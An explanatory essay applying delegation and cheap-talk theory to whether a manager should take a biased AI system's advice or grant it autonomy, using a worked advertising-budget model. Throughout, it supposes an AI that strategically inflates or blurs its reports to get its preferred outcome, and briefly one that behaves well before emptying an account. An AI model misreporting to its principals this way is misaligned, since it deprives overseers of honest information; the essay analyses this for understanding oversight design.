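# Does growing AI capability favour giving AI systems autonomy? The answer from delegation theory

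## What is the choice between an AI's advice and its autonomy?

Delegation theory is the economic study of when a person should hand a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Economists developed it with managers and their subordinates in mind, but it applies with few changes to a person and an AI system. We can use it to ask whether a more capable system should have more autonomy.

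Suppose a retailer has to set next quarter's advertising budget. Its AI system has processed years of sales records and can work out which budget would bring the most profit. The manager knows only that this budget is between $0 and $100,000. But the developers trained the system on revenue rather than profit, so it always aims for a budget $10,000 above the most profitable one. The manager can ignore the system, ask for its advice and then set the budget herself, or give it access to the company account and let it decide how much to spend.

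### The worked model

The *principal* is the person or organisation that owns the decision and bears its consequences, here the manager. The *state*, written θ, is the fact that determines the best action: the budget that maximises profit. The AI knows θ and the principal does not. From where she stands, θ is spread evenly between 0 and L, so every budget up to L looks equally likely to her. In the example L is 100, counting in thousands of dollars. L also sets the size of the *information gap*, meaning how much the AI knows about the state that the principal does not. The action a is the budget that somebody finally sets. The *bias* b is the distance between the action the AI wants and the action the principal wants, here 10, and the principal knows how large it is. The payoffs are then:

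- for the principal, −(a − θ)²
- for the AI, −(a − θ − b)²

The best budget for the manager is θ, while the AI's payoff is highest at θ + b, which is 10 higher. The manager's *loss* is the expected squared distance between the chosen budget and θ, so missing by 20 is four times as bad for her as missing by 10.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use these same two payoffs for AI systems. They favour them because an action can fit the circumstances well or badly and because larger errors are worse, though they admit that the setting is oversimplified. They also address the objection that software doesn't "want" anything. On one of their readings, an AI's preferences are shorthand for coherent behaviour. A system that reliably picks budgets 10 too high acts as if it had the second payoff, which is all the model requires.

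*Deciding alone* means the principal ignores the AI and acts on what she already knows. Her best guess is the middle of the range, 50, and her loss is L²/12, or about 833. Her typical error is roughly the square root of that, about 29.

Under *autonomy*, or full delegation, the AI chooses the action and the principal has committed not to overrule it. The AI sets the budget at θ + 10, which adjusts fully to the facts but is always 10 too high, so the loss is b², or 100.

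When an AI gives *advice*, it can send any message without penalty, and the principal cannot check the message before she chooses the action she thinks best. Economists call this cheap talk. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the term to ordinary use of AI systems, where people often accept an output with little or no verification. If the manager took the system's exact figures at face value, it would report 70 when the right budget was 60, to get the budget it wants. She knows its bias, so she would subtract 10. The system would then gain by adding more, and she would soon be unable to infer the right budget from any exact figure.

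The system can still give credible advice in a coarser vocabulary. Suppose it can say only "low", meaning that θ is below 30, or "high", meaning that θ is above 30. The manager responds with the middle of each range, a budget of 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When θ is exactly 30, the system would like a budget of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below 30 it prefers to say "low" and above 30 it prefers "high", so the manager can believe it. With a bias this large, no finer vocabulary would be credible. The manager's loss is about 308, which is much lower than if she decided alone but three times the loss under autonomy.

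That order depends on the *relative bias*, b/L. If a system had a bias of 30, she would lose 900 by giving it autonomy, more than the 833 she would lose by ignoring it. If both the bias and the range become ten times as large, every loss becomes a hundred times as large and the order stays the same.

### Why autonomy needs a promise

Suppose the manager hands over the account but keeps the right to change the figure afterwards. The system enters 70. She infers that the profitable budget is 60 and cuts the figure to match. That is sensible given what she has just learned, but a system that expects the cut will enter 80, and she will have to discount that too. The entries stop being informative, just as the exact reports did. A decision that the principal can freely revise is only advice. To get the loss of 100, she has to leave the extra 10 in place even though she can see it.

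*Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) includes this promise in its description of the field: the principal commits to a set of allowed actions, and the agent picks one after observing the facts. Economists call this set the agent's *discretion*, and full autonomy is unlimited discretion. In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the designer also commits to the rules before the AI acts.

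The worked model assumes that the human's promise holds. This is a strong assumption, since she can normally revoke the system's access whenever she likes, and the model doesn't explain why she would hold back. It makes the assumption to separate the question of what autonomy would be worth from the question of whether she can grant it. In some settings the assumption is fairly close to the truth. A manager who reads the log in the evening can't undo the spending, and someone who sets a system's permissions before a long unattended task has largely given up her ability to intervene until it ends. Where she can easily step in halfway, the figure of 100 applies to an arrangement she doesn't really have.

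### Where the theory comes from

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Bengt Holmström studied how much freedom to leave an informed agent. He circulated *On The Theory of Delegation* as a working paper in 1980 and published it in 1984. In his model, the principal cannot use pay to correct the agent's aims, so she has to guide the agent by permitting some actions and ruling out others. The manager in the advertising example likewise has no bonus to offer.

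The theory of advice goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They showed that a better-informed sender with his own aims will divide the possible states into intervals and reveal only which interval contains the truth. The "low" and "high" of the example are such intervals. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating. Crawford and Sobel cite Holmström's working paper, so the work on advice and the work on delegation were connected early. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* also credits Green and Stokey, whose paper circulated in 1981, with the approach, and distinguishes it from a second tradition in which the sender may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum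 to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof that such interval equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with keeping the decision and asking the agent for advice. He finds that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a right of veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

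The later paper *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* relaxes the assumption that the expert already knows the state, and lets him choose what to find out. An expert with authority learns which action suits him best and takes it, while a decision maker who only asks for advice discounts what he tells her. The worked model leaves out the choice of what to find out and assumes the AI has already done its research.

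### Tools and agents

People concerned about the risks of AI had a similar argument without the mathematics. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued for "tool AI". A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best, but the tool summarises the calculation for a human while the agent carries the action out. His example was Google Maps, which ranks the routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He thought a tool far safer, since a program with no aim of its own has no reason to trick anyone. In the notation above, he was assuming that b is zero. Honest advice and autonomy then both reduce the loss to zero, so the human gives up nothing by keeping the decision. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools will lose out to agents. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's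 decisions, improving the other parts can never make it more than twice as fast. Gwern also argued that systems able to choose their own data and experiments will learn better than systems that only answer questions. He passed on a warning from Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary might leave out the main drawback of a plan, in which case the advice would be biased after all. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may well involve using the tool itself as an agent, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Most of Gwern's case rests on speed and learning, but the worked model includes only the advantage that comes from knowing more. In the model, a human decision takes no time and the AI has nothing left to learn, so it probably understates the practical pressure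 towards autonomy.

### What "capability" means here

A more capable AI could be one that can handle harder problems. For example, the retailer's system might move from one quarter's advertising to the launch of a new product line, where the right budget could be anything up to a million dollars and the manager's own guess is therefore worse. In the model, L rises from 100 to 1,000. "More capable" could also mean that the AI knows the answer to the same problem more accurately. The budget still lies between 0 and 100, but this year's system knows it exactly, while last year's could only estimate it to within about 20. The worked model uses the first meaning because its AI knows θ exactly from the start and so can't become more accurate.

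Bergemann and colleagues distinguish information capability from execution capability, which is the set of actions an AI can carry out. Execution capability does not matter in the advertising example, because any system with access to the account can spend any amount. But the distinction matters for interpreting the evidence, because most measurements of AI progress test whether a system can complete a task, which requires both kinds of capability.

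The best-known of these measurements comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on its tasks, has each AI attempt them, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is unsurprising given that only 31 of the 228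 tasks in the suite described by METR (2026) take a human eight hours or longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Work that calls for judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

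How quickly AI capabilities are growing is disputed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that extending the length of tasks an AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than time-horizon charts suggest. Naam disputes the level of the capabilities and their rate of growth, but still calls them impressive. It therefore seems safe enough to assume that capabilities are growing.

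Inferring a larger L from a longer horizon is much less safe. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by the hours it would take a person, while the information gap is what the principal doesn't know. A programmer who hands over a 12-hour job that she could have done herself saves 12 hours, but there may be hardly any information gap between her and the system. A bank's fraud model may take a second to flag a payment, using patterns in millions of others that no clerk could have seen. METR's time-horizon tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can check, whereas the principal in the worked model cannot check the AI's advice at all. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, so that a newcomer could do them, but notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project. In such work the principal often knows things that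 the AI does not, and the worked model leaves these out because it assumes that only the AI has private knowledge.

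## How does a wider information gap change the choice when misalignment stays fixed?

Suppose the retailer's system keeps its $10,000 bias while the problems it works on get harder, so b stays at 10 and L grows. The loss under autonomy stays at 100, because the system always overshoots by the same amount. The loss from deciding alone grows with the square of L. In the worked model, the loss from taking advice grows roughly in proportion to L, because the manager can't learn enough from a system she doesn't fully trust. Once L passes a fairly low threshold, autonomy is the best of the three options, and its advantage keeps growing as L does.

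### Why exact advice unravels

The manager can't rely on exact figures because the system inflates them to offset whatever she subtracts. Any other code that let her work out θ from every message would fail too, because a system that saw a θ of 60 would send the message meant for 70 and get the budget it wants.

Slightly vague messages fail too. Take two neighbouring budgets that the manager might set after hearing different messages. At some value of θ, call it t, the system is indifferent between them, so its target, t + b, lies halfway between the two. The manager sets the lower budget only when she has learned that θ is below t, so that budget is below t and therefore more than b below the halfway point. The higher budget is equally far above the halfway point, so the two budgets are more than 2b apart. With a bias of 10, no advice could lead the manager to set 60 on some occasions and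 75 on others. Since the possible budgets are more than 20 apart, only a limited number fit between 0 and L.

All of this assumes that the system has the same biased aim when it gives advice as when it chooses budgets. If it overspent when it controlled the account but reported θ truthfully when asked, the manager's loss from relying on its advice would be zero, and autonomy could never do better.

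### How coarse the advice has to be

Suppose the right budget could be anything up to $240,000, so L is 240. The system can now use three messages: "low" for a θ below 40, "middle" for 40 to 120, and "high" for anything above 120. The manager again sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 20, 80 or 180. These messages are credible for the same reason as the two in the earlier example. At a θ of 120, for instance, the system wants 130, which is 50 away from both 80 and 180.

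The three intervals have lengths of 40, 80 and 120. Each is 40, or 4b, longer than the one below it, and the same 4b step appears in every partition of this kind. At a boundary t, the lower response is half the lower interval's length below t, and the upper response is half the upper interval's length above t. The system's target is b above t. The two responses are equally far from the target only if half the lower length plus b equals half the upper length minus b, so the upper interval must be 4b longer. The intuition, given by Dilmé (2022) in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, is that a sender who would like higher actions resists overstating only if the higher messages are vaguer. When θ is 100, the system wants a budget of 110. Saying "high" would get it 180, so it says "middle" and gets 80.

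This step limits the number of messages. If the lowest interval had almost no length, N intervals would have lengths of roughly 0, 4b, 8b and so on up to 4(N−1)b, which add up to 2N(N−1)b. They have to fit inside the range, so N messages are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < L.

The system can use two messages only if the range is wider than 4b, three if it is wider than 12b, four if it is wider than 24b, and seven if it is wider than 84b. For wide ranges, the largest possible N is close to the square root of L/(2b), so the range must be about four times as wide for the system to use twice as many messages.

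The loss follows from the lengths. Inside an interval of length d, the manager knows only that θ is spread evenly across it, so her expected squared error is d²/12, by the same calculation that gives L²/12 for the whole range. The chance that θ falls in that interval is d/L. Adding up d³/(12L) over all the intervals, with the shortest one at L/N − 2(N−1)b and each of the others 4b longer than the last, gives

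loss from advice = L²/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what the manager would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss that arises because they are unequal. When L is 240 and there are three messages, the terms are 533 and 267, so the total loss is 800, compared with a loss under autonomy that is still 100.

The manager and the system could also settle on fewer messages than the range allows, or on no communication at all. A manager who expects the messages to be noise will ignore them, and the system then has no reason to send anything better. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the facts, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages. The figures for advice below all use that number, so they show the best case for advice.

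### The losses as the gap grows

The pattern is easier to see if we measure in units of the bias, so that b = 1 and every loss under autonomy is 1. For the retailer, one unit is then $10,000. Its original quarterly budget, with a range of $100,000, has L = 10, and a product line launch with a budget of up to $1 million has L = 100.

| Range (L) | Messages possible | Loss from deciding alone | Loss from advice | Loss from autonomy |
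|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.33 | 3.08 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 24 | 3 | 48 | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 833 | about 33 | 1 |

In the first row, the system has only one credible message, which gives the manager no information, so asking for advice is the same as deciding alone. Her own guess is good enough that she should keep the decision. In every other row, autonomy is best. From the quarterly budget to the product launch, the loss from deciding alone grows a hundredfold and the loss from advice about elevenfold, while the loss from autonomy doesn't change. The manager's typical error on the launch (the square root of the loss) would be about $289,000 if she decided alone, $57,000 if she took advice and $10,000 if she gave the system autonomy.

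Advice gets worse with a wider range, even though the system has seven messages to choose from instead of two, because the wider range adds longer intervals and the top message is always the vaguest. For the launch, the lowest of the seven messages narrows the right budget to a band of about $23,000, while the highest narrows it only to the top $263,000.

The exact rate of growth comes from rearranging the loss formula:

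loss from advice = b(L−b)/3 + (L/N − 2bN)²/12.

When N is as large as the range allows, L/N and 2bN differ by at most 2b, so the last term is at most b²/3. The loss from advice therefore lies between b(L−b)/3 and bL/3. As L grows, the ratio of these bounds approaches 1, and so does the ratio of the loss to bL/3. The loss is exactly 8 at L = 24, and 33.01 at L = 100, where the upper bound is 33.33. About half of the loss comes from having too few messages and the rest from their uneven lengths.

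As the gap widens, advice removes a larger share of the manager's original loss, rising from 56% at L = 8 to 83% at L = 24 and 96% at L = 100. But the 4% that remains at L = 100 is still 33 times what she would lose under autonomy, so she might wrongly decide not to hand over the account if she looked only at how much she had learned from the system.

With autonomy, the bias makes the manager overspend by $10,000 every time. With advice, she doesn't overspend on average, because she allows for the bias when she interprets each message, and her whole loss comes from what the vague messages leave out. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) use the same payoffs in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* and note, following Crawford and Sobel, that the decision-maker's loss equals the uncertainty remaining after she hears the message, while the informed party loses that amount plus b². At L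 = 24, then, the manager loses 8 and the system 9 with advice, compared with 1 and 0 with autonomy. Both would prefer autonomy, and with advice the system does worse than the manager even though its own bias makes the messages vague.

### The thresholds

Two thresholds determine which arrangement is best. Advice carries information only if at least two messages are possible, which requires b to be below L/4. Autonomy beats deciding alone if b² is less than L²/12, which means b is below about 0.289L.

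The last term of the rearranged formula is a square, so it can't be negative, and the loss from advice is always at least b(L−b)/3. That is greater than b², the loss from autonomy, whenever b is below L/4. Advice carries information only when b is below that same threshold, so in this model autonomy beats plain advice whenever plain advice is useful. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to every form of talk that leaves the principal free to choose, including talk through a neutral mediator, so better-worded messages could not make advice beat autonomy in these cases.

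For the retailer, with b fixed at 10, the manager should decide alone if the range is narrower than about $34,600. Between $34,600 and $40,000, she should give the system autonomy even though its advice would be worthless, because guessing is now slightly worse than accepting its constant overspending. Above $40,000, its advice becomes informative, but autonomy is still better. As the range widens, the best arrangement changes only once, from deciding alone to autonomy, and relying on advice is never best.

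Autonomy still beats informative advice without the squared penalty, which punishes the occasional large errors that come with vague advice. The 2000 working-paper version of Dessein's article lists the principal's risk aversion among the things that affect the benefit of delegating. If the manager instead minds an error in proportion to its size, so that missing by 20 is just twice as bad as missing by 10, and the system feels the same way about missing its own target, its credible messages stay the same. With b = 1, her average error under advice is 1.25 at L = 8, 2.33 at L = 24 and about 4.7 at L = 100, against 1 under autonomy. Autonomy's lead grows more slowly than before because the average error from advice now rises with the square root of L. Autonomy now beats her own guess only when b is below L/4, rather than 0.289L, so the narrow band in which autonomy was best and advice was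 worthless disappears.

### Beyond the even distribution

So far every value of θ between 0 and L has been equally likely. Dessein's theorem, which favours delegation when the conflict is small enough relative to the uncertainty, also covers other distributions. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, describe the comparison behind it: as the conflict becomes very small, the principal's payoff from delegation approaches the best possible payoff faster than her payoff from communication does.

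Dilmé works out how fast advice improves. He assumes that θ lies in a bounded range, with a probability density that is positive everywhere in the range and changes smoothly. When the bias is small, the squared length of the interval around any θ is proportional to the bias. For the even distribution, the squared length is about 8bθ, so an interval near the top of the range in the product launch should be roughly $280,000 long, close to the $263,000 in the exact solution. Dividing the squared length by 12 and averaging over the range gives bL/3 again.

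His formula also shows that a moderate tilt in the distribution changes the loss from advice only slightly. The loss is about 0.31bL if the largest budgets are three times as likely as the smallest, with the likelihood rising in a straight line between them, and about 0.35bL if the reverse is true. The loss under autonomy is b² in every case, because the system overshoots by b whatever the facts are.

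Dessein and Dilmé study a shrinking bias rather than a widening gap. But if we stretch a distribution without changing its shape, only the relative bias b/L affects the ranking, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the bias. Therefore, for any distribution that meets Dilmé's conditions, if the bias stays constant, autonomy is better than plain advice once the gap is wide enough.

The threshold of L/4 applies to the even distribution, so it is harder to say how wide the gap has to be for other distributions. Deimen and Szalay cite a 2015 paper by Chen and Gordon on Beta distributions, which can be bell-shaped, tilted or heaped up at both ends. Chen and Gordon find combinations of bias and variance for which informative advice is possible and beats delegation. The even distribution is therefore a poor guide when the bias is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

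The effect of a wider information gap also depends on how close together the possible facts are. Suppose the right advertising budget is $0 if a regulator blocks the product and $100,000 if the regulator approves it, and the system already knows which. Its bias is still $10,000. If the regulator blocks the product, the system would like to spend $10,000, but its only available lie is "approved", which would lead the manager to spend $100,000. That is much further from its target than $0, so it tells the truth. The manager gets the budget exactly right, whereas under autonomy she would lose 100. If the second possibility were $1 million instead, the information gap would be far wider and the system would have even less reason to lie. A wider gap therefore favours autonomy when there are many possibilities close together, which lets the system shade its reports slightly, but not when they are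 few and far apart compared with the bias.

The theorem also has little bearing on disagreements that vary with the facts. In the model that Deimen and Szalay study, the decision-maker bears the cost of changing a plan, so she agrees with the expert when conditions are as expected and disagrees more the further they depart from that. Their illustration is the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, before which BP used 6 centralizers in its well instead of 16, although experts had suggested significant changes. Deimen and Szalay don't claim that their model describes the case adequately. When the decision-maker wants three quarters of the adjustment that the expert wants, communication beats delegation if conditions are spread evenly, but delegation wins if they follow a triangular distribution with the same variance, which makes extreme conditions more likely. Stretching either distribution doesn't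 change the ranking, because the disagreement grows with the range. Autonomy's lead in the table therefore grows steadily only if the bias stays fixed while L rises.

Foerster and Habermacher point out that when objectives differ considerably, a decision-maker may put up with noisy advice to keep control. This can happen under other distributions but not in the worked model, where any bias large enough to make autonomy worse than deciding alone has already made advice worthless. The theory's answer is therefore probably least certain when a system is badly misaligned and its principal still has a fair idea of what to do, which is the case where people worry most about AI autonomy.

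### When the best arrangement is still a bad one

The best of the three arrangements can still lead to a large loss. Suppose a system has a bias of $100,000. On a decision with a range of $300,000, the manager loses 7,500 by deciding alone and 10,000 by giving the system autonomy, so she keeps the decision. On a decision with a range of $1 million, she loses about 83,300 by deciding alone, 30,800 with advice and 10,000 with autonomy, so she hands it over. With autonomy, the system overspends by $100,000 in both cases. It is no safer on the larger decision, but her own guess is much worse and its advice can't make up the difference.

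The manager might also do better by not taking on the larger decision. Her loss on the smaller one was 7,500, which is lower than her loss on the larger one under any of the three arrangements. The launch may well be worth the extra loss, but the model takes the decision as given and doesn't include what the company could gain from the launch.

The model also leaves out any chance of disaster. A system with autonomy misses by exactly b every time, so the payoffs don't account for one that behaves well for months and then empties the account. Suppose the original system, with its bias of $10,000, is back in charge of advertising, and the manager accounts for this risk by adding a fixed penalty of 1,000 for giving up control, ten times the loss that autonomy already causes. She would then prefer advice until the range reached about $340,000, and autonomy after that, because the loss from advice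 keeps growing while the penalty doesn't. With any fixed penalty, she would prefer autonomy once the range was wide enough. But if the penalty grew with the range and was always at least bL/3, she would always prefer advice. Such a penalty seems plausible if harder problems also give the system more opportunity to do damage.

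## Does the result hold under other models of capability?

So far we have assumed that an AI becomes more capable by taking on harder problems, and autonomy's advantage over advice has grown without limit. But an AI can also improve by learning more about a problem it already handles, or by gaining options that its principal doesn't have. The principal may also have knowledge of her own, and the AI may have some choice about what it learns. Autonomy does less well under most of these changes, and under some of them advice is better.

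### Sharper knowledge of the same problem

Suppose the retailer faces the same quarterly advertising decision, with a range of $100,000 and a bias of $10,000, but replaces its system each year with a more accurate one. R² measures the system's accuracy as the share of the variance in θ that its estimate explains. It is 0 if the estimate adds nothing to what the manager already knows about θ and 1 if the estimate always equals θ.

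The manager starts with an uncertainty of L²/12. A system with autonomy removes a share R² of it, then adds its bias to whatever it estimates, so

loss from autonomy = (1 − R²)L²/12 + b².

Deciding alone still costs L²/12. Autonomy is therefore better than deciding alone only if

R²L²/12 > b².

If L is 12, the left side is 12R². A bias of 2 makes the right side 4, so the system has to explain more than a third of the variance. A bias of 4 makes the right side 16, and 12R² is at most 12, so no gain in accuracy would justify autonomy. The retailer's system, with its bias of 10 and range of 100, passes the test once it explains 12% of the variance.

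With this kind of progress, autonomy's advantage over deciding alone can't exceed 733, the value it reaches when the retailer's system knows θ exactly. Beyond that point, greater capability strengthens the case for autonomy only if the company also gives the system harder problems.

The comparison between autonomy and advice depends on how finely the system's estimates vary. The system's remaining error adds equally to the losses from both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the estimates are spread evenly over a band of width RL, the results for a wider information gap still hold with RL in place of L. But a system with little evidence may reach only a few different estimates, in which case it can advise honestly.

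*Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) models an expert who learns from a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test succeeds with probability θ/L, so if the right budget is $60,000 out of a possible $100,000, 60% of tests succeed on average. After n tests, the expert has explained a share n/(n+2) of the variance. With three tests, the retailer's system has four possible estimates: $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. If its estimate is $40,000, it wants a budget of $50,000, which is no closer to $60,000 than to $40,000, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. With a fourth test, the estimates are only about $17,000 apart, and the system can gain by exaggerating. The manager can then believe only a report of whether the estimate is among the two lowest or the three highest.

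Applying their condition for credible messages to the retailer gives these losses, with 833 for deciding alone:

| Tests | Variance explained | Loss from advice | Loss from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 556 | 656 |
| 3 | 60% | 333 | 433 |
| 4 | 67% | 417 | 378 |
| 5 | 71% | 323 | 338 |
| 8 | 80% | 300 | 267 |
| No limit | 100% | 308 | 100 |

Advice is better with up to three tests, and again with five, when the estimates happen to divide neatly into three credible groups. With six or more tests, autonomy is always better. The fourth test gives the system more evidence but makes its advice worse, because the manager loses more from the vaguer report than she gains from the extra evidence. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011), an early version of this work, also finds that the value of information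 doesn't always rise as the expert learns more.

For a fixed problem, if the bias is small enough, the best arrangement shifts from advice to autonomy as the system becomes more accurate, though not smoothly. A weak system is a better adviser than the baseline model implies, because it has too little information to gain from distorting its reports.

### A principal with knowledge of her own

The manager may also know things that aren't in the sales records, such as the company's unannounced plans. Suppose the right budget is the sum of two independent parts. The system knows one part, which is spread evenly over a range of 100, and the manager knows the other, which is spread evenly over a range of M.

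If she takes advice, she still loses 308, because she works out what she can from the system's message and adds her own part exactly. If she hands over the account without telling the system her part, it has to guess, so the loss from autonomy rises from b² to b² + M²/12. Advice is better once M is above 50, half the range of what the system knows.

She could brief the system first. But she knows it will overspend by 10, so she has a reason to understate her part, and a system that expects this will discount what she tells it. Her briefing therefore becomes vague in the same way as the system's advice. The briefing still helps, and advice is now better than delegation only when M is above about 72.

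*Allocation of Decision-making Authority* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) studies this problem for a chief executive and a division manager who prefers larger investments. Each has private information about the most profitable investment, and neither fully reveals it to the other. The chief executive is more likely to delegate when the manager's information is more important, and less likely when her own information is more important. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-making Authority within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2011) found the same pattern in a survey of executives, with chief executives delegating less when they know a project well.

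A larger bias can also lead to more delegation. Suppose M is 80. With a bias of 7, the retailer's manager loses 223 with advice and 231 with autonomy, so she should keep the decision. With a bias of 8, she loses 263 with advice and 261 with autonomy, so she should hand it over. The extra bias makes the system overspend more, but it damages the system's advice to her more than her briefing of the system. *Allocation of Decision-Making Authority* gives this explanation and contrasts it with Dessein's model, where more bias never increases delegation. The margins are tiny, and with a bias of 9 she should keep the decision again, so the example is a reason to distrust simple rules about bias and discretion, not a reason to trust biased systems.

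Whether a more capable AI should have more autonomy now depends on how the principal's knowledge changes. If L grows and M doesn't, autonomy is eventually better. But the manager will probably know more about a large product launch than about one quarter's advertising. Suppose M is always a tenth of L and she can't brief the system. If she hands over the decision, she loses M²/12 because the system lacks her knowledge. That loss grows with the square of L, while the loss from advice grows only in proportion to L. With a bias of $10,000, autonomy stops being better once L passes about $4 million. If she can brief the system, even vaguely, autonomy remains better. The result therefore depends largely on whether she can put her knowledge into a prompt, which isn't possible for a lot of workplace knowledge.

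### Yes-or-no decisions

A budget can take any value, but many decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan or accept a paper. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) compare advice with delegation for such decisions. In their model, a project is either good or bad, and the agent has imperfect evidence about which. The principal and the agent lose the same amount from accepting a bad project, but the agent gains more from a good one.

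Suppose the retailer is considering sites for new shops. A good site earns $1 million, a bad one loses $1 million, and 40% of sites are good. If the manager knew nothing more, she would turn them all down. Her system scores each site's evidence from 0 to 1, but it treats a good site as worth $1.5 million. With the pattern of evidence in Garfagnini and colleagues' main example, the system recommends every site that scores above 0.5, while the manager would prefer a cut-off of 0.6.

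If she follows every recommendation, she earns $150,000 per site on average, compared with $160,000 from an unbiased system and nothing from deciding alone. She knows the system's standard is a little low, but she can't correct for it by opening part of a shop, and if she rejects every recommended site she gives up the $150,000. So she follows the advice, and the result is the same as if the system had autonomy. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds whenever the agent's bias is small enough for its advice to influence the decision.

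In this example, the manager would ignore the system's advice only if it valued a good site at more than $6 million. Its recommendations would then include so many bad sites that she would do better to reject them all. She would neither gain nor lose from the advice, whereas giving the system autonomy would lose her money. If most sites were good enough that she would accept them by default, she would follow the system's advice however biased it was, because a system biased towards opening shops would recommend rejection only when the evidence was poor.

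Better evidence helps the manager here, but gives her no reason to move from advice to autonomy. If she has evidence of her own, she has a positive reason to keep the decision. She could decide the clear cases herself and hand the doubtful ones to the system. Garfagnini and colleagues show that this does exactly as well as asking the system for a yes or a no and weighing its answer against her own evidence. She can do better still by asking for a finer grading, such as "yes", "borderline" or "no", because she can then act on a borderline report when her own evidence is strong.

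Another rule in the model requires both sides to approve a project. This is worse for the principal than advice, although it sounds safer, because an agent that knows somebody else must also approve can lower its own standard. The result deserves some attention because companies often rely on this sort of double approval to control AI systems, but it assumes that the agent adjusts its standard strategically.

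### An AI that chooses what to learn

In the worked model, a system that knows θ also knows θ + b, so it can't learn what the manager wants without learning what it wants itself. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, by Deimen and Szalay, treats these as two separate things to learn. The principal and the expert agree on the existing plan, but news would change the best plan for each of them. Her best plan is ω and his is η. Both vary around the existing plan with the same variance σ², and their correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1. The expert can learn about either plan as precisely as he likes, without effort or expense. The principal sees how precisely he has studied each plan but not what he found.

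An expert with authority learns η exactly and carries it out, so the principal's loss is the expected squared distance between the two plans, 2(1−ρ)σ². An expert who only gives advice has to consider whether she will believe him. If he studied only his own best plan, she would move just a fraction ρ of the way he suggested, and her mistrust would also make his messages vague. He does better to learn ω exactly and η only imprecisely, with just enough imprecision that his best estimate of what suits him is also the best estimate of what suits her. He then has no reason to distort his report, so she follows it completely. Her loss is (1−ρ)σ², half her loss under autonomy, whatever the correlation.

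Setting σ² at 833 and ρ at 0.94 makes this case comparable with the retailer. The manager's loss is then 100 under autonomy, as before, and 50 under advice. If the system already knew its own best plan exactly and had no choice left about what to study, her loss under advice would be about 139, and autonomy would again be better. With information fixed in this way, autonomy is better whenever ρ is above two thirds. Advice is better here only because it influences what the system studies.

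The principal must be able to observe what the expert chooses to learn. An expert who could secretly study which plan is best for himself would do so, and the principal would expect this and discount his advice. Deimen and Szalay have in mind someone like an in-house consultant, whose employer can see which files he requests. An AI agent whose searches and file requests are logged might come close to this. A system that acquired most of its knowledge in training fits less well, because it can't easily show that it has stayed ignorant of something.

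Large disagreements must also be fairly likely. Advice is clearly better only if the distribution of news has fatter tails than the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose tails are fatter than a bell curve's. With the Laplace distribution, the expert is indifferent between several ways of studying. If ρ is below two thirds, advice is better whichever he picks. If ρ is above that, advice is better only if he doesn't learn too much about his own best plan. The argument fails with the even distribution of the worked model, because two messages are then enough to convey 75% of what the expert knows, however biased he is. He can therefore study what he likes without losing much influence.

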